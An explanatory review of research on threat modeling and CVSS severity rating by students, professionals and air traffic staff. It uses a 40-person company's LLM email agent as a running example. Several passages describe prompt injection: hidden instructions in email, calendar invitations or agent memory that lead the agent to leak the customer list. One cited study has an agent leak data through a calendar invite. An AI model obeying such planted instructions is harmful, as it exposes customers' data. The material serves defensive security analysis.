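Team D includes theft of the customer list because that threat is why it restricts the agent. None of these five threats appears on both teams' lists, although both teams applied STRIDE correctly to what they believed about the system.

Team C's belief would be reasonable for an ordinary mail program but is false for an LLM, and a first-time user would not learn the difference from the STRIDE table. Team D's list is sound only while the restriction exists. If someone lifts it because the agent can't answer questions about prices, the two threats that Team D excluded become possible again, and neither is in its threat model.

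Sometimes both assumptions are defensible. Suppose the model vendor's contract promises to delete customer data. A team that trusts the contract will leave out the threat that the vendor keeps the data, while a more suspicious team will include it. One participant in the 96-model study assumed that delivery companies could be trusted because they had signed service agreements.

Whoever writes the reference list also has to make this choice, so a team's recall depends partly on whether it shares that person's assumptions. This can explain only part of the newspaper students' low recall, because their instructors had settled the main assumptions for them.

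### What a reviewer could find in a list of assumptions

With a written list of assumptions, anyone who knows how LLMs work would see Team C's mistake. A reviewer with both teams' lists could see the contradiction about incoming mail even without that knowledge. SecureDrop, an open-source system that whistleblowers use to send documents to news organizations, publishes its security assumptions so that outsiders can challenge them.

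A corrected assumption can also help with other agents. *Threat Modeling for AI* argues that products built on the same model can share assumptions about it, as long as someone keeps the justifications up to date. The 2025 paper adds that the consequences still differ between products. A model that may follow instructions in a stranger's email is a much bigger problem in an agent that can send money than in one that only sorts mail.

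Reviewers would have more trouble working out what an assumption excluded. About 70% of the students' assumptions, and 58% of the experts', stated a condition without explaining its effect on the threats. Even with the complete threat models, the researchers could not work out why participants had made 14 of the 640 assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen therefore recommend recording the condition and the threats it excludes, so that someone can reconsider those threats if the condition proves false. They also describe a template by Shostack for recording what happens if the assumption is wrong and who is following it up. With such a record, whoever lifts Team D's restriction could see which two threats to put back.

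A reviewer may also share the team's point of view. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) gives the example of an implanted medical device that only health professionals configure and monitor. Constantly broadcasting personal data would be a serious breach of privacy from the patient's perspective. A hospital's reviewer might accept the assumption that only professionals use the device and never consider who else could receive the signal.

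The list is least useful for assumptions that nobody realizes they are making. Team C might never write down that mail is only data, because most office workers have had no reason to think otherwise. The threat would then be missing without explanation, just as if the team had run out of time. A reviewer could handle this case by asking every team whether text from outsiders can change what the agent does, but someone has to know to ask. Neither team thought about calendar invitations, so neither listed them, and a reviewer comparing the two sheets would find no disagreement about them.

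## Judging whether threats are real and how severe they are

After listing possible threats, a team has to discard those that don't apply, a step called validation, and then rank the rest by severity. Both tasks take less imagination than listing threats. A team that never thought of malicious calendar invitations might still judge that threat well if someone else had listed it. But a team that wrongly dismisses a real threat during validation is no better protected than one that never thought of it.

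### Separating real threats from invented ones

In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and fabricated threats and asked them which were real. Two groups worked with a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between the parts of a system in order, and one of them also had a data flow diagram.

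*Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025) reports that the data flow diagram (DFD) had no significant effect on how well students sorted the threats. Performance with and without the DFD was statistically equivalent, so any difference was probably too small to matter, not just too small for the experiment to detect. Students who had both diagrams still perceived the DFD as more useful. A team's opinion that its diagram helped is therefore weak evidence that it did.

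A small pilot gives no sign that the DFD helps people who have no other diagram. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, showed 41 students ten real and ten bogus threats to two common software tasks. About half of the students had advice from an LLM. Among the rest, those with a DFD judged 12.5 of the 20 threats correctly on average, and those with only a written description judged 14.3 correctly. Guessing would give 10. Each group had only about ten students, so this doesn't show that the diagram did harm. More worryingly, the students with the DFD dismissed four of the ten real threats on average, and those without it dismissed between two and three, so a company that used people like these to filter a complete list of threats would lose a substantial share of the real ones.

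Some of the "wrong" answers may also be defensible. In one threat, an outsider without an account submits code to a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Mbaka and Tuma call this threat bogus because GitHub lets owners protect their code against such changes. That reason holds only if the owner has turned that protection on, so the correct answer depends on an assumption, as it did for the two teams that disagreed about incoming mail.

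These experiments used ordinary software. A diagram of an agent would probably help even less, because it doesn't show whether the model obeys instructions in an email. But a company that already has its agent running can test some threats directly, for example by emailing a hidden instruction to a test mailbox. If the agent obeys, the threat is real, but it may still be real if the agent doesn't, because the agent may act differently next time.

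### How a CVSS score is built

The usual standard for ranking software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rater makes eight separate judgments about each flaw, and a formula combines them into a score from 0 to 10. The weights below are for version 3.1, which was still the most widely used version when *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) appeared, although version 4.0 was already out.

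| Component | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
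| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much damage the attack does to each | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The first four components measure how easy the attack is:

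exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The last three measure the damage:

D = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Scope has no weight of its own, but determines which formulas apply. If scope is unchanged:

impact = 6.42 × D

score = impact + exploitability

If scope is changed, the low and high weights for privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5, and the formulas become:

impact = 7.52 × (D − 0.029) − 3.25 × (D − 0.02)^15

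score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

The score is rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. A flaw that does no damage scores 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

### What education and experience improve

Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, tested how security training and experience affect these judgments. They recruited 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals, typically with about six years' experience. None had used version 3 of CVSS. After an introductory seminar, each participant had 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws with it from short written descriptions. The researchers compared these ratings with the official ones from the group that maintains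 CVSS.

The table shows the average size of the error, where 1 means one step away from the official answer, such as "low" instead of "high". Attack complexity and user interaction have only two answers, so their figures are the share of wrong answers.

| Component | Untrained students | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Attack complexity | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
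| Privileges required | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| User interaction | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Confidentiality | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Integrity | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Availability | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Security education helped most with judging the three kinds of damage, where it cut the odds of an error by more than half. It didn't help with judging user interaction, which untrained students and security students both got wrong 45% of the time, barely better than chance. User interaction was also the only component on which professionals clearly did better than security students.

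Among the thirteen professionals who gave details of their background, knowledge of attack techniques roughly halved the odds of an error on attack vector and attack complexity. Each extra year of experience cut the odds of an error by 14% for user interaction and 20% for privileges required. These figures are rough because the group was so small, but they suggest that rating severity takes several separate skills, so someone can be good at rating one component and poor at another.

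Raters' confidence was a weak guide to their accuracy. Those who felt sure made fewer errors on confidentiality and integrity, but not significantly fewer on the other five components. One untrained student rated every component of a flaw in Microsoft's fax software incorrectly and reported being confident.

Most wrong ratings were only one step off, and Allodi and colleagues consider the overall scores only marginally off. The participants also had about three minutes per flaw and no access to the software. An office manager would probably do worse than the untrained students at rating attack vector. It is harder to predict how well the manager would rate damage, because the students were rating unfamiliar products, while the manager knows what losing the customer list would cost.

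### Experienced raters who disagree with themselves

Allodi and colleagues left out the scope metric because even the designers of CVSS argued about its correct value. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) included it in a survey of 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each person rated four of eight flaws, nearly all of common types.

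About 60% of participants rated scope "unchanged" and 40% "changed" on each of the five flaws tested, whatever the official answer was. Two raters picked at random would therefore disagree about 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. One participant also compared the choice to a coin toss.

The raters had nearly as much trouble judging user interaction in stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker leaves malicious code on a web page and it runs for anyone who opens the page. The official guidance counts opening the page as interaction. Only 58% of the raters agreed, although this is one of the most common flaws on the web. The case closely resembles a hidden instruction left in a mailbox.

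Years of using CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while rating were more accurate, but about 30% of raters had never read it. This is encouraging for non-specialists, who can read documentation faster than they can gain years of experience. Reading it would not fully solve the problem, since the personal factors that Wunder and colleagues measured explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

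Nine months later, 59 of the participants re-rated two flaws they had rated before, mixed with two new ones. 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, 27 up and 24 down, so the raters had not simply become stricter. Some of the disagreement between two teams is therefore probably noise that would also appear if one team did the work twice.

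Survey participants rated alone, but 55% said coworkers always or often review their scores at work. Review probably removes some noise, but it may also hide how a score was reached. One participant admitted to choosing an attack vector arbitrarily to get a score that felt right. About 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, and 80% still found it useful.

### One email, two priorities

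Suppose the office manager and an IT generalist at the 40-person company rate the email whose hidden line makes the agent send customer details to a stranger. They agree that the attack comes over a network, has low complexity and requires no privileges. They also agree that it does high damage to confidentiality, low damage to integrity and none to availability. This gives D = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1, or about 0.657.

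The agent reads the mailbox when an employee asks for a summary. The office manager argues that employees ask for one every morning, so the attacker needs no one's help. The IT generalist replies that nothing happens until someone asks. They also disagree about scope. The office manager thinks a flaw in the agent damages a separate system, the customer database. The IT generalist counts the agent and the database as one system because the company gave the agent access to the database.

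| | Office manager | IT generalist |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | None | Required |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Impact | 4.72 | 4.22 |
| Score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.1 (High) |

If the company's rule is to fix critical threats this week and high ones this quarter, the customer list may stay exposed for another three months. Either disagreement alone would have changed the band, since each produces a score of 8.2.

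The official guidance on web pages supports the IT generalist's answer on user interaction. The precedents on scope could support either answer. Wunder and colleagues treat "changed" as correct for cross-site scripting, where the harm occurs in a visitor's browser, and "unchanged" for an SQL injection flaw, where it occurs in the application's database.

A colleague might argue that attack complexity should be "high" because the agent follows hidden instructions only some of the time, which the attacker can't control. That change would lower the IT generalist's score to 5.9, which is Medium.

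### Adding likelihood to an agent's score

That last argument uses attack complexity to express a probability, which CVSS has no dedicated metric for. FIRST, the organization that maintains CVSS, stresses that CVSS measures severity and not risk, although 56% of the raters in Wunder and colleagues' survey used it in risk assessments. Leaving out likelihood is a serious gap when the system is an agent. Suppose a hidden instruction works in 2% of the emails that carry one, and 50 such emails arrive in a year. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. A rater who guesses 0.2% instead of 2% gets about 10%. Few companies could tell which guess is closer, though attack trees offer a structured way to estimate likelihood.

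The damage varies as well. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) planted instructions in the data of a test agent with email, calendar and file tools, and graded the worst action in each run on a seven-level scale. With an older, cheap model and no defense, 60% of runs affected an outside party or shared data. Another 8% did irreversible damage only to the user's own data, and 2% escalated through a chain of harmful actions. Three other models did nothing harmful in any run. The runs used different tasks and instructions, so chance explains only part of the spread. Still, a company's threat rating could become wrong when the vendor replaces the model, even if the company changes nothing.

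Owiredu-Ashley also tried a defense that removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email. The standard test then recorded no successful attacks. But in one run the agent leaked the information by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event.

Researchers have to adapt existing severity scales to LLMs. When no known flaw matches a threat, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) adapts the CVSS answers for a similar flaw and records the reasons. Severity ratings also depend on which scale is used. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same LLM threats with CVSS and with OWASP's risk rating, which includes likelihood. OWASP's method usually gave the higher severity, and it rated six threats Critical, while CVSS rated none that high. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), which examines add-on "skills" for agents, data exposure averages only 1.84 on CVSS 4.0, but an LLM judge still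 marks skills that expose data as suspicious. Two teams should at least agree on a scale before they compare priorities.

There is little evidence on whether people agree when they rate agent threats. *Beyond the Mandate* had eight experts rate threats on a scale designed for AI, to test whether they would arrive at the researchers' severity bands. Even close agreement would reveal little about office staff, because the raters were experts. Many of the ratings may also have been easy, since only eight of the 48 threats in the full catalog reached the High band in any of the five deployment architectures analyzed. The researchers scored each threat separately for each architecture it applied to, so a company can't simply copy a rating from another company's deployment.

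Rating defenses raises similar problems. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of AI security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in nearly all. They disagreed mostly where documents described a control but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. The 40-person company would have this problem if it had a written rule that the agent must not open the customer database while reading outside mail, but couldn't show that anyone enforced it.

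Using LLMs as raters improves consistency more than correctness. Owiredu-Ashley had three models from different companies grade 188 of the test runs, and their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But all three graded every chain of escalating actions, the most severe level, two levels too low.

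## Working professionals at two car companies and New York City's cyber command

Students did nearly all the threat-finding described so far, on systems they weren't responsible for. Working professionals know their systems better and face the consequences of any threats they miss. The main studies of them cover several groups, none of which closely matches a business team that deploys an agent.

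| Group | Security knowledge | Knowledge of the system | Earlier threat modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker's staff | Mostly trained or expert | Each team included people who knew it well | Mostly none |
| Engineers at a self-driving company | Little or none | Deep | Mostly none |
| New York City cyber staff | Mostly high | Their own daily work | None in practice |
| Medical-device specialists | High | New to the devices shown, but familiar with the field | Part of the job |
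| Business team deploying an agent | Little | Knows the business but can't inspect the model | Usually none |

### Two methods at two car companies

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared two methods at two automotive companies. One makes trucks and buses and has more than 100,000 employees. Its teams analyzed a way for drivers to update a truck's software from a phone. The other is a younger, smaller company that develops self-driving technology, and its teams analyzed a rig that tests driving components with simulated sensor data. The study had 15 participants, including two students who only observed.

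At each company, one team used STRIDE element by element and the other used eSTRIDE, which some of the researchers had developed. A STRIDE team lists threats first and ranks them at the end. An eSTRIDE team starts by listing the system's assets and rating how much each asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. It then follows the important assets from source to destination and skips threat types that don't endanger a highly rated property. For the truck's software update, integrity matters a great deal but confidentiality doesn't, so the team can skip information disclosure.

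In the imaginary 40-person company, an eSTRIDE team might rate the confidentiality of the customer list as high and trace the list from the database, through the agent, to outgoing mail. The team would then find the leak that the agent's combined permissions allow. But if nobody thought of suppliers' bank details as an asset, the team would have no reason to check the agent's memory for false ones.

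The teams had three hours of training at the truck maker and five at the self-driving company, then did the analysis over the next two days.

| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| of which high priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| of which medium priority | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
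| of which low priority | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Incorrect threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Working time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

The eSTRIDE teams found 23 high-priority threats in total, compared with 10 for the STRIDE teams, but did not find them any sooner. Each company had only one team per method, so the difference could come from the people rather than the method. Tuma, who helped create eSTRIDE, also assessed the threats, although the companies' experts discussed the doubtful cases.

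The self-driving engineers had a precision of 77% with STRIDE and 70% with eSTRIDE, slightly below the 81% that students achieved on the newspaper system. Most of the engineers' errors were harmless: 18 of their 26 incorrect threats were duplicates. The truck maker's STRIDE team had security training, but its precision was only 44% because 13 of its 15 incorrect entries contained too little information to assess.

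The novice teams at the self-driving company found nearly six correct threats an hour, and the security-trained teams at the truck maker found about three. The teams analyzed different systems, so this doesn't show that novices are faster, but Tuma and colleagues noticed a likely reason for the difference. The security-trained teams argued at length about whether each attack was feasible and discarded many that weren't, while the novices rarely had that discussion. Tuma and colleagues suggest that a company short of experts could accept a faster, less precise analysis and hire an expert to validate the results. However, an expert who only checks a finished list will remove wrong threats but may not notice missing ones.

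Neither self-driving team reported any elevation-of-privilege threats, and the student teams had seldom found any either, so knowing a product well doesn't seem to be enough to identify them.

The novices also had trouble setting priorities. The researchers agreed with 73% of the threat priorities set by the truck maker's STRIDE team, but only 32% of those set by the self-driving company's STRIDE team. The researchers lowered half of the second team's ratings, typically from high to medium. A company that followed the original ratings would have spent much of its effort on the wrong problems.

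### How much the teams missed

Tuma and colleagues had no reference list, so they could not calculate recall. But comparing the two teams' lists gives an upper limit on each team's recall, because a complete reference list would include every correct threat that either team found.

The self-driving company's two teams found 58 different correct threats, of which 14 (24%) were found by both. The STRIDE team found 40 of the 58, so its recall was at most 69%, and the eSTRIDE team's was at most 55%. The truck maker's two teams found 19 different threats, of which six (32%) were found by both, so recall was at most 63% for STRIDE and 68% for eSTRIDE. Actual recall was lower if both teams at a company missed any threats. The self-driving company's STRIDE team found six of the 17 high-priority threats (35%).

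The overlap might have been larger if both teams had used the same method. Some of the disagreement was also about feasibility. Of the six threats that only the truck maker's STRIDE team reported, the eSTRIDE team had considered three and decided the attacks wouldn't work. Tuma judged each threat by the assumptions of the team that reported it, so a threat could be correct for one team and irrelevant for the other.

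A larger experiment at Carnegie Mellon University did use a reference list, made up of threat types that professionals had identified. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) summarizes the results from more than 250 people, from novices to professionals, who worked in teams on an aircraft maintenance app and a drone. They used three methods: STRIDE; Security Cards, a deck of prompts about attackers and the harm they could do; and Persona non Grata, in which the team invents an attacker with particular motives and skills.

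No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Teams using Security Cards found the most threat types overall, but their results varied substantially, as did those of teams using STRIDE. Persona non Grata gave the most consistent but narrowest results, so a company that chose a method for its consistency could end up with shorter lists of threats. Mead reports all participants together, so the results don't show how much professional experience helped.

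Evidence about engineers who know a product but lack security training is still limited. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it’s very technical*, note a similar shortage of evidence about open-source developers.

### Specialists who don't follow a procedure

Specialists would presumably follow a fixed procedure if that made threat models reliable. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) watched 12 medical-device security specialists, most with at least a decade of experience, threat-model invented devices. Each specialist worked alone on two of three devices (an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer), had up to half an hour for each, and could use any approach.

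In 11 of the 24 reviews, the specialists mixed approaches or followed no clear structure. In six they went through the components one by one, and in one they went through pairs of connected components. In the other six they followed a use case from beginning to end, such as a surgeon's hand movement traveling through the system to the robot's arm. Half of the specialists changed their approach between the first device and the second.

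The professionals often thought of a defense before the threat it addressed, or without mentioning the threat at all. Only five named elevation of privilege, but all 12 recommended controls on what users may do. A scorer who looked only for named threats would have marked down the other seven for missing a threat that their controls addressed.

None of the specialists checked for gaps in their finished threat model. Only two raised the possibility that one attack could harm many patients, although the US regulator asks manufacturers to analyze it. Thompson and colleagues studied how the specialists worked but didn't measure how well they did, so their results can't show whether the flexible approach finds more threats than a systematic one. The specialists also relied heavily on their memories of problems in earlier devices, which a sales manager who copied their flexible approach would not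 have.

Eleven of the 12 considered how a hospital's or clinic's circumstances would affect the defenses. For example, some hospitals run their own system for managing logins, while others need the manufacturer to provide one. The same problem arises when a vendor sells one agent to many companies. The vendor may understand the agent much better than its customers do, but it doesn't know that one customer has given the agent a login that can edit every record.

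### Two hours of training in New York

New York City Cyber Command defends a city government with about 300,000 employees. *The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modeling there in 2017. The 25 participants who completed the study made up 37% of the organization's staff. Eighteen were technicians, such as security engineers and network administrators, and the rest worked in leadership, policy or support. They averaged almost 15 years of experience in IT and security, but none had used a threat modeling method in practice.

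The researchers taught them Center of Gravity, a method adapted from military strategy. Each participant states an objective, lists the assets that serve it, and picks the one that everything else depends on. The participant then works out what that asset must do, what it needs in order to do it, and how those needs could fail. Finally, the participant considers who or what could cause each failure and writes a defense plan.

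One security analyst, for example, protected the city's workstations. He chose their intrusion detection software as his central asset. That software needs up-to-date descriptions of known threats, so someone who tampered with the updates could stop it from detecting intrusions. The analyst's plan included checking the integrity of each update before installing it.

Training consisted of a one-hour class and a one-hour individual session in which participants applied the method to their own jobs. They took 37 minutes on average to complete the analysis. The 25 plans contained 147 proposed measures. Participants said 33% of these were new, 31% improved on existing defenses, and the city already had 36% adequately in place.

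Two of the organization's leaders, who had also learned the method, scored the plans together. They judged that 24 of the 25 would address the threats identified, and that 16 had enough detail to implement. They also accepted the vulnerabilities that all 25 participants had listed. These totals include ratings of "somewhat likely"; counting only "likely" and "extremely likely", the leaders endorsed 16 plans and 13 lists of vulnerabilities. They knew the city's systems well and spotted a fake entry that the researchers had added. But they assessed only what the participants had written, so their scores are closer to precision than to recall.

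Stevens and colleagues found no significant effect of job, education or experience on whether participants chose a suitable central asset. This is weak evidence that they don't matter, because the estimates from 25 people were extremely imprecise. Jobs did affect what kind of asset people chose. Sixteen of the 18 technicians picked a security tool or another piece of technology, while four of the six people in support roles picked something like relationships, funding or policies. A team drawn from one department may therefore overlook the same things. One administrative employee with no technical role recognized the danger of a wiki and a shared drive with wide-open permissions, which suggests that people without a security background can make some useful findings.

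### What the city changed

A week after their sessions, six participants turned a meeting-room wall into a board for tracking urgent fixes. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 participants had carried out at least one measure from their plans, and 20 were using ideas from the method in their daily work. The city eventually acted in eight areas. For instance, participants had pointed out that employees often kept access they no longer needed after changing jobs, so the city began reviewing permissions monthly.

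The researchers measured the results of three changes over 120 days:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A second login step for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts |
| 1,331 new sensors on unmonitored machines | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial in which outside researchers looked for flaws | Found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, which the city fixed |

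The five accounts are the strongest evidence that the training prevented harm, because the attackers failed at a step that hadn't existed before. The sensor figures are harder to interpret. The city's lead engineer for the sensors thought all 541 attempts could have led to successful attacks or outages, but nobody can know how many would have. The three web server flaws were real, but the participants hadn't found them, though one participant had recommended paying outsiders to look for flaws.

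The study had no control group, and the city reorganized its cybersecurity department partway through, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Most were standard advice, such as the second login step. But the city had been following the applicable security standards without adopting these measures, so the training at least seems to have prompted people to act.

### Why an incomplete list can still be useful

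These results look much better than the newspaper students' average recall of about a third, but recall compares a list with an ideal one, while Stevens and colleagues compared the city's defenses with its earlier ones. Even a three-item list can greatly help an organization that lacks a second login step on its privileged accounts.

The New York study also could not detect missed threats. Its security data came only from the new defenses, so an attack by a route nobody had listed would not have appeared in the results.

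The city could also choose from 25 people's ideas. Seven participants recommended the second login step, four recommended the extra sensors and one recommended paying outsiders to find flaws, so at least 13 recommended none of the three changes that produced measured results. The city would probably have gained much less from asking a single employee.

Practitioners interviewed for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) also valued the process of threat modeling more than the quality of the resulting document, and some credited threat modeling with preventing a ransomware attack. One thought that trained development teams could manage everything except the "last 5%", which only security experts would see. The self-driving engineers missed far more than 5%, so such confidence is risky when no expert is available.

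How much protection a partial list of threats gives depends on what its fixes do. Suppose a team at the 40-person company finds only three of the twelve threats on the consultant's list, a recall of 25%: the former employee's login, the agent's excessive database access and the instructions hidden in mail. Deleting the old login works regardless of what else the team missed. Restricting the agent to the record of the customer it is helping does even more, because it prevents the agent from leaking the whole customer list even if hidden instructions arrive by a route the team never listed, such as a calendar invitation or the agent's memory.

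If the team instead installs a filter that removes hidden text from incoming mail, an attacker can put the same text in a calendar invitation. The team would have correctly identified a serious threat and blocked the route it knew about, but the customer list would still be exposed.

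## Air traffic staff given catalogs of threats

A common remedy for missed threats is a catalog, which is a ready-made list of threats and the measures that counter them, called controls. The newspaper students had a catalog of threats in the form of threat trees, and eight of the ten teams still found fewer than 40% of the threats. But those students had never worked at a newspaper. A company would hope that staff who know the business well do better, because they lack only security knowledge, which a catalog might supply.

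*Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016) reports two experiments on catalogs of threats, one with students and one with air traffic management staff.

### A control tower without a window

Both experiments used a new kind of airport control tower, in which controllers sit in a distant center and watch the runway through cameras and radar. Participants applied a risk assessment method designed for air traffic staff with little security background. The researchers had already listed what needed protecting, so participants only had to identify threats and choose controls. They had two days and worked either with one of two catalogs or without a catalog.

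| | Air traffic catalog | General catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organization | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security |
| Threats | 32 | 621 |
| Controls | 51 | 1,444 |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |
| Links between threats and controls | Inside each entry | In a separate section |

The first experiment, in February 2014, involved 18 master's students working in pairs. Most knew a little about security and almost nothing about air traffic. Five pairs received the air traffic catalog and four received the general one.

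In May, 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies each did the same task alone. Nine had security knowledge and six did not. All six non-specialists and four of the specialists received a catalog. The other five specialists worked without one.

Independent industry experts rated each set of threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Threats specific to the remote tower earned a 4, and others earned a 2. The researchers preferred ratings to counts because anyone with a catalog can produce a long list by copying it. The ratings are therefore closer to a measure of precision than of recall. An expert could mark down a list for obvious gaps, but nobody counted the threats it missed.

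The experts did not always agree. One rated a professional's controls "bad" because the professional had accepted high-impact risks such as radar jamming, and the other rated the same controls "fair".

### Non-specialists with a catalog, specialists without one

| Professionals | Number | Average rating, threats | Average rating, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security knowledge, with a catalog | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
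| Security knowledge, no catalog | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Security knowledge, with a catalog | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |

The non-specialists with a catalog scored 0.3 points below the specialists without one. If the two groups were equally good, a gap in threat ratings at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. The researchers also could not show that the groups were equivalent, which they defined as being within 0.7 points of each other. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from 1.1 points worse to 0.5 points better for the non-specialists. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a catalog can make up for missing security knowledge.

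The researchers have become more cautious about this result. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, reported that non-specialists with catalogs produced work "of the same quality" as specialists without them. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023), in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, call the same comparison inconclusive and say it would need a bigger sample. The later reading is right, because failing to find a difference among 11 people is very weak evidence that there is none.

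A bigger gap in the design is that every non-specialist worked with a catalog, so the experiment can't show whether the catalogs helped them. They might have done just as well using only what they knew about control towers.

"Specialist" is also a generous label, because participants reported their own security knowledge and only three of the 15 had any experience of assessing security risks, none of them more than two years. Matching the specialists' performance would therefore be a modest achievement.

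The grouping is also uncertain. An appendix to the thesis gives each professional's ratings but labels seven people as having security knowledge, not nine. Under those labels, non-specialists with a catalog average 2.79 for threats and those without one average 2.88, so reclassifying four people nearly closes the gap.

The evidence that catalogs help specialists is stronger, though it comes from only nine people. Specialists with a catalog scored 1.3 points higher on threats than those without, a gap that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Greater experience doesn't explain the gap, since specialists with a catalog had worked for 4.5 years on average and those without for almost 14. The gap also remains under the appendix's labels.

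Specialists with a catalog listed about 23 threats each, compared with 14 for specialists working from memory. Non-specialists with a catalog listed 12, though they had at least 32 in front of them. A catalog does not seem to be enough if the reader can't tell which entries matter.

The best-rated threats came from someone with both security knowledge and the air traffic catalog. One of the experts praised this analysis as the only one to include a threat to air traffic itself, in which aircraft get too close to each other. The other 14 people also worked for air traffic companies, but apparently none of them listed such a threat, so knowing a business well doesn't guarantee that people will use that knowledge in a security exercise.

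### What novices need that experts don't

The choice of catalog made little measurable difference to the students. Pairs with the air traffic catalog averaged 3.33 for threats and 3.27 for controls, while pairs with the general catalog averaged 3.08 and 3.58. *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016) concludes that the two catalogs worked equally well, but nine pairs provide only weak statistical support for equivalence. The students still considered the air traffic catalog more useful. The ratings the students received look better than those of the non-specialist professionals, but the students worked in pairs and the experts expected less of them.

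To find out how people use catalogs, Labunets and colleagues also held group interviews with 20 air traffic experts, who averaged seven years of experience in risk assessment. Senior experts tended to think first and open the catalog afterward, to check that they had forgotten nothing and to put their findings into standard terms. Novices rely on the catalog to find threats in the first place. They therefore need help that an expert can do without:

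- a clear structure and a manageable number of entries, so that they can find the relevant ones
- a direct link from each threat to the controls that address it

One professional with the air traffic catalog said that finding controls for a known threat was "really a mechanical task". Users of the general catalog had to match threats to controls themselves. A participant without a catalog watched neighbors get lost in the pages of theirs and keep coming back with the same two or three items.

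Security experts complained instead that the entries were too generic. Novices were more satisfied, which Labunets attributes partly to their inability to judge a catalog's quality. A team's satisfaction with its catalog is therefore a poor reason to trust the result. These findings also rest on participants' opinions, since the researchers did not vary the catalogs' features one at a time.

### Recognizing threats instead of remembering them

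With a catalog, people don't have to think of a threat before they can assess it. They only have to recognize that an entry applies. An office manager may never think of old logins as a threat, but would probably remember who left last month if the catalog listed "former employees keep their access." For an entry like that, knowing the company matters more than knowing security.

*Identifying the Implied*, by Riaz, King and colleagues, provides better evidence that prompts make people's work more complete. Their software reads a description of a system sentence by sentence and suggests templates for security requirements, which state what the system must do to be secure. For example, one sentence says that a hospital system will let users view a patient's discharge instructions. This implies that the system must keep the instructions confidential and record who viewed them.

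The experiments involved 205 participants at universities in three countries. On average, those who received suggestions found 84% more of the requirements on the reference list than those who worked without them. The improvement was statistically significant in the original experiment and in two of three replications. Individuals still missed several requirements. A printed list might help less, because the software also did the searching that novices with the general catalog had struggled to do themselves.

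A shared catalog should also make teams' lists more alike, because the teams choose from the same entries and use the same names, but none of these experiments measured the overlap between lists. The students' results suggest that any such effect is limited, since the five pairs with the same 32-threat catalog listed anywhere from 15 to 53 threats. Some pairs presumably repeated an entry for several parts of the tower.

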